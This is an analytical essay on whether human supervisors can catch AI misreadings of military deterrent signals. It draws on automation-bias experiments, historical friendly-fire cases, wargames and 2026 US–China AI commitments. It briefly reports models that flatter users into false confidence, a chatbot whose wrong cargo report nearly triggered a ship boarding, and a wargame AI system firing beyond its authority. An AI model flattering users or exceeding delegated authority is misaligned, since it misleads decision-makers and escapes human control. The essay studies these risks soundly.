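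The same study contains two signals of restraint. Claude wrote that Iran had "responded weakly" to the American strikes of June 2025, as some human observers had thought after Al Udeid, but it still expected a much stronger response this time, and Iran did strike across the region. In early March 2026, Iran apologised to neighbouring countries and was rumoured to be seeking a ceasefire. The models mostly doubted that the fighting would ease, because they reasoned that Iran had lost so many leaders that nobody could make an offer and enforce it. They reached this political judgement, which missile-tracking data could not have supplied, without dismissing the apology as a trick.

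This is better evidence of how models read signals than the invented crises provide, but Li and colleagues present it as a case study, not a benchmark. A model that predicted war after every build-up would have looked just as perceptive in February 2026. To distinguish such a model from one that reads signals well, researchers would also need build-ups that ended without war. They can't use the carrier deployment of 1996 or the alert of 1969, because the models' training data includes how those ended. They have to wait for new crises, and only some of the roughly five that occur each year involve a show of force.

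## Whether a human supervisor would correct the misreading

A machine that misreads a signal does little harm if a person reviews its conclusion and rejects it. Armed forces say that people will make the important decisions, and several nuclear powers have promised one another the same. RAND's grid also associated human decisions with a lower risk of escalation. If people do stay in charge, they might reject most of the bad advice that results from misreadings.

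### Why armed forces want control

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), in the Texas National Security Review, makes this case about nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that many warnings about AI assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Commanders want systems that work, so they test them strictly and are slow to adopt software they cannot fully check. Leaders also want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted people on board the new B-21. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. American law now calls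 for this too, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

Horowitz expects states with weaker second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, to be more tempted to automate. A government with a few vulnerable missiles might lose them if it spent an hour checking a warning, so it has more reason to let software react. One that trusts its submarines to survive can take that hour, because it could still retaliate afterwards. He therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. Russia fits this pattern less well, because it has many missile submarines but has also announced an unmanned nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. Horowitz suggests that it may be compensating for weaker conventional forces.

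This is a convincing reason to doubt that the United States will soon hand a launch decision to a computer. It is less reassuring about states that fear a first strike, which are also the states a rival's show of force would alarm most. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may want fewer people between themselves and a launch. His argument also applies less to conventional weapons. A ship's air defences can start a clash at sea, and a navy has no reason to slow them down because its country's submarines are safe.

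A government may even give up control on purpose, as the players in RAND's game did when they made their missile defences fully autonomous. In the podcast episode *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz discuss how automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible.

The larger difficulty is that a person can keep the final decision and still depend on a machine to know what is happening.

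### What the supervisor sees

Nobody can look at everything that modern sensors collect, so software selects and labels the part that reaches a supervisor. In the invented example of a surge of aircraft, a system trained without examples of shows of force greatly overestimated the chance of an attack. A supervisor who knew about that gap could correct the estimate, but one who saw only a red symbol marked "possible attack" would lack the information to do so. Software may also narrow the choice of response. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders may receive menus of options that leave out creative solutions, such as, perhaps, a private message to the other side.

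A supervisor who doubts the AI's label needs time to investigate it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Horowitz replies that software that detects a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. This is true if leaders use the extra minutes to think, but they might respond sooner instead.

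Even with enough time, people may not check a system's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make them follow a wrong recommendation or do nothing because no alarm has sounded. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a particular problem for deterrent signals because they are unusual. If a system labels routine flights correctly for most of the year, its operators will already trust it when it has to label a show of force.

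Language models may add to the problem. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton School in which users checked a model's answers less and less, and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. It also cites a Princeton paper which found that models that flatter their users gave them false confidence in what they already believed. If an analyst who suspects an attack asks a model for its opinion, the model may therefore only restate the suspicion in better words.

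How much a supervisor helps depends on whether they have information that did not come through the software. Suppose the software misreads one signal in ten. If a supervisor with separate sources overlooks a fifth of these mistakes, 2% of all signals stay misread. If a supervisor who works from the software's labels overlooks four-fifths of them, 8% stay misread, which is only slightly better than the 10% with no supervisor.

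### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a mistake got past several people before somebody caught it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an American intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

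Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war", though a boarding would not necessarily have led to one.

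Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that all this happened under direct human supervision, which is a fair point against relying on a human in the loop alone. But people also stopped the operation. They had time to because preparing to board a ship takes hours.

The chatbot misidentified a cargo rather than misreading a signal, but a wrong judgement about an opponent's intent could reach readers the same way. It would also be harder to catch, because intent is harder to verify than a cargo. The report's familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work, so its readers had no particular reason to suspect a chatbot's mistake. Adding a line stating which conclusions came from AI would have taken almost no effort.

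### How often cadets followed bad advice

In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. This comparison group came from the survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries used in Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

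Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described that source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

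| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct recommendation, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because it covers only the cases where the recommendation was wrong. Cadets followed about one in twelve of these recommendations, less than half the public's rate. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

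They interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. The figure looks much too high for that, since the advice was right in roughly half the trials and cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

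Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, although the well-tested sources were no more likely to be right. Whether the source was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues consider it a sign of good judgement that well-tested sources swayed the cadets more, and outside a laboratory it usually would be. But a commander who hears that a warning system passed extensive tests might be similarly reassured, even if the tests included no shows of force.

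The experiment probably understates how hard it is to supervise a system that interprets intent. Participants decided for themselves before they saw any advice, whereas a warning officer may see the software's label first. In the easier rounds, participants could also check the picture against a guide, but a supervisor has no such guide to an opponent's intent. The experiment also could not measure whether people fail to act when no alert appears, which is how a supervisor would miss a peace offer that the software had not flagged.

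### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Real cases show people correcting machines, overruling them wrongly and believing them when they should not have.

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported American missiles in flight. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research centre, the system gave the alert its highest confidence level. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. Petrov concluded that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He also said later that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles, a judgement about American intentions that no satellite could have made.

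Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he had a low opinion of the equipment. An officer who had seen it work without fault for ten years might have believed it. Horowitz accepts that slightly too little trust in a good warning system could be a useful safeguard. The Irregular Warfare Center's view that a report from Petrov would almost certainly have led to retaliation seems too strong, since officers above him would also have had to believe the alarm.

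In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry made the narrower finding that the recorded data showed a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending aircraft with a military code. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and took the airliner for a fighter about to attack. Its failure to answer their radio warnings seemed to confirm this, though the pilots may not have realised that the ship was addressing them.

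During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified both jets as incoming missiles, and the crews had very little time to question the classification. Horowitz cites the shootings as an example of automation bias. That is probably right, but the crews also believed they might be the missiles' target, and waiting could have killed them if the classification had been correct.

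| Case | What was there | What the machine reported | What people concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Missiles in flight | A false alarm |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | An airliner | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A fighter about to attack |
| Patriot, 2003 | Friendly jets | Incoming missiles | Incoming missiles |

These cases became famous because they were dramatic, so they can't show how often supervisors succeed. None involves a machine misreading a deterrent signal. The *Vincennes* comes closest to a misreading of any kind, but there the crew drew the wrong conclusion about an aircraft's purpose from data that should have reassured them.

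A supervisor can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose that software misreads ten signals in a hundred. A supervisor who corrects seven of those mistakes but wrongly overturns five of the ninety correct readings leaves eight errors, two fewer than the software made alone. If fear leads the same supervisor to overturn eight correct readings instead of five, there are eleven errors, one more than the software made alone.

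Newer equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets in the Red Sea and hit one. RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain* reports that investigators found poor tracking, identification failures and badly aligned data networks aboard the ship. They still concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an enemy missile. The ship fired at both jets within about a minute, too quickly for a warning from outside the ship to save the first jet.

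### A game in which the players kept control

A wargame held at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025 supports part of Horowitz's argument. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, describes the game from a participant's view. Keating, congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese military officials in a crisis over Taiwan. Both sides had sent forces to the area for exercises, and a Chinese militia vessel had fired on an American helicopter.

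A naval commander asked the players for permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the fleet's defences, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. It had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The players switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later, as scripted, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of those aboard. The United States began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and war seemed close.

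Every group that played the game kept the requirement for human approval, however bad the crisis became. This is some evidence that people with a policy background want to keep control even when giving it up might gain them time. It is weaker evidence about real Chinese generals, who would risk losing their own ships.

The game cannot show whether a human supervisor would correct a misreading, because the players never got the chance. The system fired without first presenting its wrong interpretation to them for approval, and they then had to deal with the consequences of an accident. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, told Keating that meaningful human control requires at least that a system not exceed the authority it has been given. The fictional system did not meet that requirement.

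A different script could have tested that judgement. Suppose that one in a hundred of the ships and aircraft near the fleet is really attacking, and that the system correctly identifies 95% of attackers and 95% of harmless craft. For every hundred craft, it would flag about one real attacker and five harmless ones, so the players would have to refuse about five of every six requests to fire. Giving players that stream of requests, including one prompted by an exercise, would provide much better evidence of whether human approval works.

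### What armed forces had fielded by late 2026

The decision-support systems that armed forces have publicly described mainly find targets and combine data. The best known is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which uses image recognition and other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using it matched a targeting cell of more than two thousand people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces also used Anthropic's tools in the attack on Iran. Ukraine's Delta combines battlefield sensor data, and Israel's Lavender searches databases of suspected combatants.

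Supervisors may make their most important decision before the software produces any targets, when they choose what level of confidence to accept. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve each target the Lavender software suggested. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If that level is low, careful operators can follow the rules exactly and still approve many mistaken targets.

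Supervision also takes trained people. After an American strike on a school in Minab killed at least 175 people, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades. It is still unclear whether AI contributed to the strike.

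As far as is publicly known, none of these systems is mainly meant to judge why an opponent has moved its forces, so for now they are less likely to misread a deterrent signal than to misidentify a building or ship. But general-purpose language models have no fixed task, and officers already consult them. Keating mentions that the American commander in South Korea told reporters he regularly uses ChatGPT to help with command decisions. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", with decision support for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

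Schuler reports that American military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that three senators demanded investigations into such failures after the incident with the Chinese ship became public. Nobody outside these organisations knows how often analysts ask a chatbot what a rival's exercise means, or how often the answer reaches a commander as an ordinary intelligence report.

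## Sending signals when the reader may be a machine

A government usually has to choose a signal without knowing how much its opponent relies on software to interpret it. It may know that the opponent owns a certain drone or warning system, but not how the software labels an exercise, or whether an analyst will paste an official statement into a chatbot.

The choice matters if people and machines are good at reading different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that people understand a subtle gesture 80% of the time and a machine understands it 30% of the time. A blunt, standardised message gets through to people only 60% of the time, because they tend to dismiss it as routine, but to a machine 90% of the time. If q is the probability that the reader is a machine, then the chance of success is

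subtle gesture: 0.8 − 0.5q

blunt message: 0.6 + 0.3q

The blunt message is better once q exceeds 25%. A sender that doesn't know whether q is 10% or 60% can send both messages or try to learn more about the opponent's software.

### What players did when they knew less about a rival's AI

In crisis games run in early 2023 and reported in 2024, CSIS, a research organisation in Washington, tested how much such knowledge matters. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS had scripted Purple State to escalate whatever the players did. It randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that one group's intelligence estimate described Purple State's AI and the other's left its extent unknown.

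In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups did not differ significantly in the mix they chose or in how escalatory it was on average. No player relied on only one kind of pressure.

The two groups may still have differed in which options they preferred. CSIS had rated the options from 1 to 6 by how far they would escalate the crisis. The informed group chose the mildest options ten times and the uninformed group four times, while the uninformed group more often chose options rated 3. CSIS suggests that informed players trusted an AI-equipped rival to notice a faint signal, and that uninformed players were probing to see what the rival could do. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few dozen choices, several of them made by the same people.

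The informed players wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft and worried that Purple State's warning systems might not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. But they reasoned that reconnaissance is common and war is rare, so a system that works with probabilities would be unlikely to predict war. This reasoning holds if the system's records include enough reconnaissance flights. As a precaution, the players wanted to explain themselves to Purple State's leaders through diplomats.

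By the third round, Purple State had attacked targets across the region, including Green State's early-warning radars and bomber bases. The groups' choices now differed significantly. The informed players chose limited strikes, and some said they were signalling to the rival's algorithms as well as its leaders. The uninformed players struck harder, though without nuclear weapons, partly to make up for what they did not know. CSIS concluded that intelligence gaps about a rival's AI make escalation more likely, but only once fighting has begun.

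Both parts of that conclusion are weakly supported. With so few players, the games could easily have missed a real effect on early strategy. If 50% of one group and 80% of the other would normally choose some option, a comparison of two groups this size would fail to detect the difference more than half the time. The third-round result was the only significant one among at least six comparisons. If none of the differences were real, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. CSIS also describes the informed group's rival as having AI that was "known and balanced", so those players may have felt safer because the two sides were equal, not because they knew more. CSIS asks for more participants, including more from outside the United States.

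### Letting an opponent watch the tests

If people attack more forcefully when they don't know how a rival's machines behave, the rival may benefit from revealing it. Sacks reaches a similar view by considering how the four cases of his autonomous blockade might change.

| Vessels behave predictably | Opponent convinced | Sacks's name for the case | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tripwire Deterrence | The most stable case |
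| No | Yes | Tripwire Bluff | The opponent discovers the bluff |
| Yes | No | Single-Side Uncertainty | The opponent sees convincing tests |
| No | No | Brinkmanship Deterrence | Better training data make the vessels reliable |

A state that starts in the bottom row has to improve the weapon and then let others see that it works. Sacks therefore favours testing autonomous weapons in the open. He accepts that a rival that watches the tests also learns how to beat the weapon. But he thinks a public demonstration may still deter more than secrecy, partly because an opponent that sees one new weapon is likely to suspect there are others.

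Open tests help when the opponent recognises a blockade but doubts that it will act. They probably help less than Sacks hopes, because the owner chooses the test conditions, and a vessel that stops every target in calm water may behave differently among fishing boats and jamming. Sacks also points out that autonomous weapons need good data about an adversary's behaviour, which gives the adversary a reason to behave deceptively in peacetime to spoil the data. The more often states do this, the less any machine can learn from past manoeuvres about what a genuine warning looks like.

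The approaching ships in Sacks's example have crews, who can hear a warning on the way and turn back. If the ships were autonomous too, the warning would have an effect only if their owner put the blockade line into their software or kept a radio link to them. Sacks says signals between machines make the problem more complex and leaves them to later research.

### Repetition, notice and agreed codes

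Confidence-building measures are arrangements that reduce mistrust or prevent escalation between states. Puscas lists verification, limits on military activity and exchanges of information among the traditional kinds. Most predate AI, but some may suit software well because they replace a hint with a date, a number or a fixed phrase.

Repeating a signal through several channels mainly makes it more likely to be detected, which is the first step of reading it. If a message has a 30% chance of getting lost in each of three channels, and the channels fail independently, the chance that it gets lost in all three is 0.3³, or less than 3%. The crew of B-59 might have understood the practice depth charges if Washington's explanation had reached them by a second route.

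Repeating a message does little to help with the third step, inferring why the sender acted, unless each channel adds something new. If a speech, a diplomatic note and a radio broadcast all describe a deployment as an exercise, they make one claim three times. A system that counted them as three independent reassurances would overstate the evidence for peaceful intent, just as one that counted ten effects of a single exercise as ten signs of war would overstate the evidence for an attack. Sending the tanker aircraft home would add more evidence than a fourth announcement would.

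Advance notice of military exercises is meant to help observers infer the purpose of troop movements. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement among European, North American and Central Asian states, governments should give at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 or more troops and invite foreign observers to most exercises with 13,000 or more. Software can compare a notice with sensor data and flag a unit that is in the wrong place or has stayed too long. This could considerably improve a warning system trained on too few shows of force.

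Advance notice works only if it reaches the person or software interpreting the sensor data. Norway told Russia in advance about the research rocket it launched in 1995, but the information did not reach the officers at the radar. Software could make this kind of failure rarer if it received the notices, or more common if everyone wrongly assumed that it did. Advance notice is also a poor fit for many deterrent signals, because a government that sends aircraft carriers in response to this week's missile tests can't announce the deployment six weeks ahead.

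Agreed codes help a machine identify signals and, within narrow limits, infer what they imply. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other by aiming guns or missile launchers. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 Pacific countries including the United States and China adopted in 2014, contains similar advice and a list of short coded signals for manoeuvres. A machine that reads literally can handle these signals because each has one agreed meaning. The code also makes breaches more informative, since a ship that aims its fire-control radar is doing something that careful captains avoid. But the code is voluntary, and its vocabulary covers turning, stopping and launching aircraft, with no way to say that a country would fight for an island.

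These rules also depend on someone being on board. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a study by Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at CNAS. The study found that existing rules either require precautions such as a constant lookout or cover only crewed craft. In 2021, CNAS had proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement. Shugart tested several possible measures in a wargame with the Hoover Institution. In the game, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines in the South China Sea, and both the United States and China deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft.

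The experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused or broke them. Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by doing so, since American engineers would probably program their craft to behave that way anyway, and that accidents are less likely if even one side is predictable. He compares it to driving carefully among reckless drivers.

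It would be sensible for the United States to publish rules for its drones even if China did not, because they would help a Chinese analyst or program to infer what an American drone was doing. If American drones always stayed 500 metres from other ships, one that came within 100 metres would plainly be either malfunctioning or giving a warning. China would have to publish its own rules to help American software interpret Chinese drones.

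### Marks that software can check

Software can identify a protected facility more reliably from a digital mark than from a painted symbol. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross on an ambulance. A hospital would attach a signed electronic certificate to its computers or networks, and an attacker's software could look for the certificate before doing any damage. The designers want attackers to be able to check without revealing themselves, because otherwise they might not check.

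The emblem identifies an object without showing its user's intent. This is enough for a hospital, whose function stays the same from one hour to the next. But a bomber on a demonstration flight could continue to a target instead of turning back, and no certificate issued at take-off could rule this out. The red cross also has legal protection, since using it to disguise an attack can be a war crime, whereas the law of war permits many other forms of deception. Similar marks would therefore be more useful on hospital ships, rescue aircraft and perhaps unarmed drones than on the forces that states use to make threats.

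### Cheap signals and published rules

With nearly all these remedies, a signal simple enough for a machine to read tends to be easy to fake. In the invented example of a surge of aircraft, the chance of an attack after the surge was 6.5%. Suppose the neighbour can broadcast a standard message meaning "this is only an exercise", and does so in 90% of cases when it has no plan to attack. The more often an attacker would also send this message, the less it should reassure a reader.

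| Chance that an attacker sends the message | Probability of attack after the message |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 6.5% |

At 90%, the message is worthless. An attacker also has more reason to send it after learning that the defender's software lowers its alert level in response, so the message may work well in trials and then lose its value when a defender depends on it.

States already exploit published thresholds that only people apply. For their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the number at which the Vienna Document would have required them to invite observers. Several Western governments thought the real number was much higher. Software that follows a fixed rule would make such behaviour easier, because an opponent could rehearse against a copy of it. The informed players in the CSIS games discussed ways to spoof the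 AI that helped the rival's leaders analyse the crisis, hoping to gain an advantage without further escalation. If they had succeeded, the rival would have had good reason to distrust the next genuine signal.

Authentication solves part of the problem. A sender can digitally sign a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it. This would stop a third country or a hacker from forging a Chinese reassurance to an American system, but China, or any other owner of a genuine key, could still sign a false message.

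The message could make lying harder by including a promise that the reader can check. For example, "our aircraft will stay 200 kilometres from your coast until Friday" commits the sender to something that radar can monitor, whereas "this is an exercise" commits it to almost nothing. An attacker could still make the promise falsely, but it would have to keep its aircraft 200 kilometres away until the attack began, and the defender would have more warning when they came closer. This applies the older idea of costly signals, and software is well suited to checking whether the sender keeps its promise. However, the promise would expire on Friday, and a breach might leave the defender little time to respond.

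The other safeguard is to limit what an automatic signal can do. A defender could let a signed message delay an attack and summon a person, but never let it switch off a radar or lower an alert. Like a default of holding fire, this gives a cheater some time, but a person can end the delay by calling the other side. The call also gives that person information that did not come through the software. Together, signatures and human confirmation answer the objection fairly well for warning systems and decision aids, but poorly for a ship with a missile two minutes away.

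### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Officials who want to confirm a signal with people in another country need someone there to call. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments published commitments to set up a dialogue on AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Both provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", with the next one in or by November. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government wrote "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term.

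Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz says it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to report. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, adds that the two governments had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China had not said who would take the calls. It also suggests that the false American report about a Chinese ship, which CNN had revealed a week earlier, helped bring about the channel. The timing is consistent with this, but as the commentary notes, neither government has connected the two.

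A channel for AI incidents would be most useful after an obvious malfunction, such as a drone ramming another country's aircraft. The drone's owner could explain that nobody had ordered the collision, which none of the models in Payne's tournament did after an accident. When an AI system misreads a military exercise, however, both sides may fail to realise that AI was involved. The side that misread the exercise trusts its own system, and the side that held it sees only an unexpectedly hostile reaction. Ordinary military communications probably matter more in that case, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on them. Such communications help only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

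The statements about human control that followed in November rest on weaker evidence. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. The more specific claim, that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, comes from a television interview that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the next day.

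Even Bessent's own version varies. In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations. Read literally, the first version would forbid a ship's missile defences from firing automatically, while the second would allow it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. A narrower but firmer commitment came in November 2024, when both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden included the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

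If both countries kept to Bessent's version, a government sending a signal could at least expect a person to be involved before the other side launched a major operation in response. But he was describing only the decision to launch. The analysis leading up to it could still come from software that had misread the signal.
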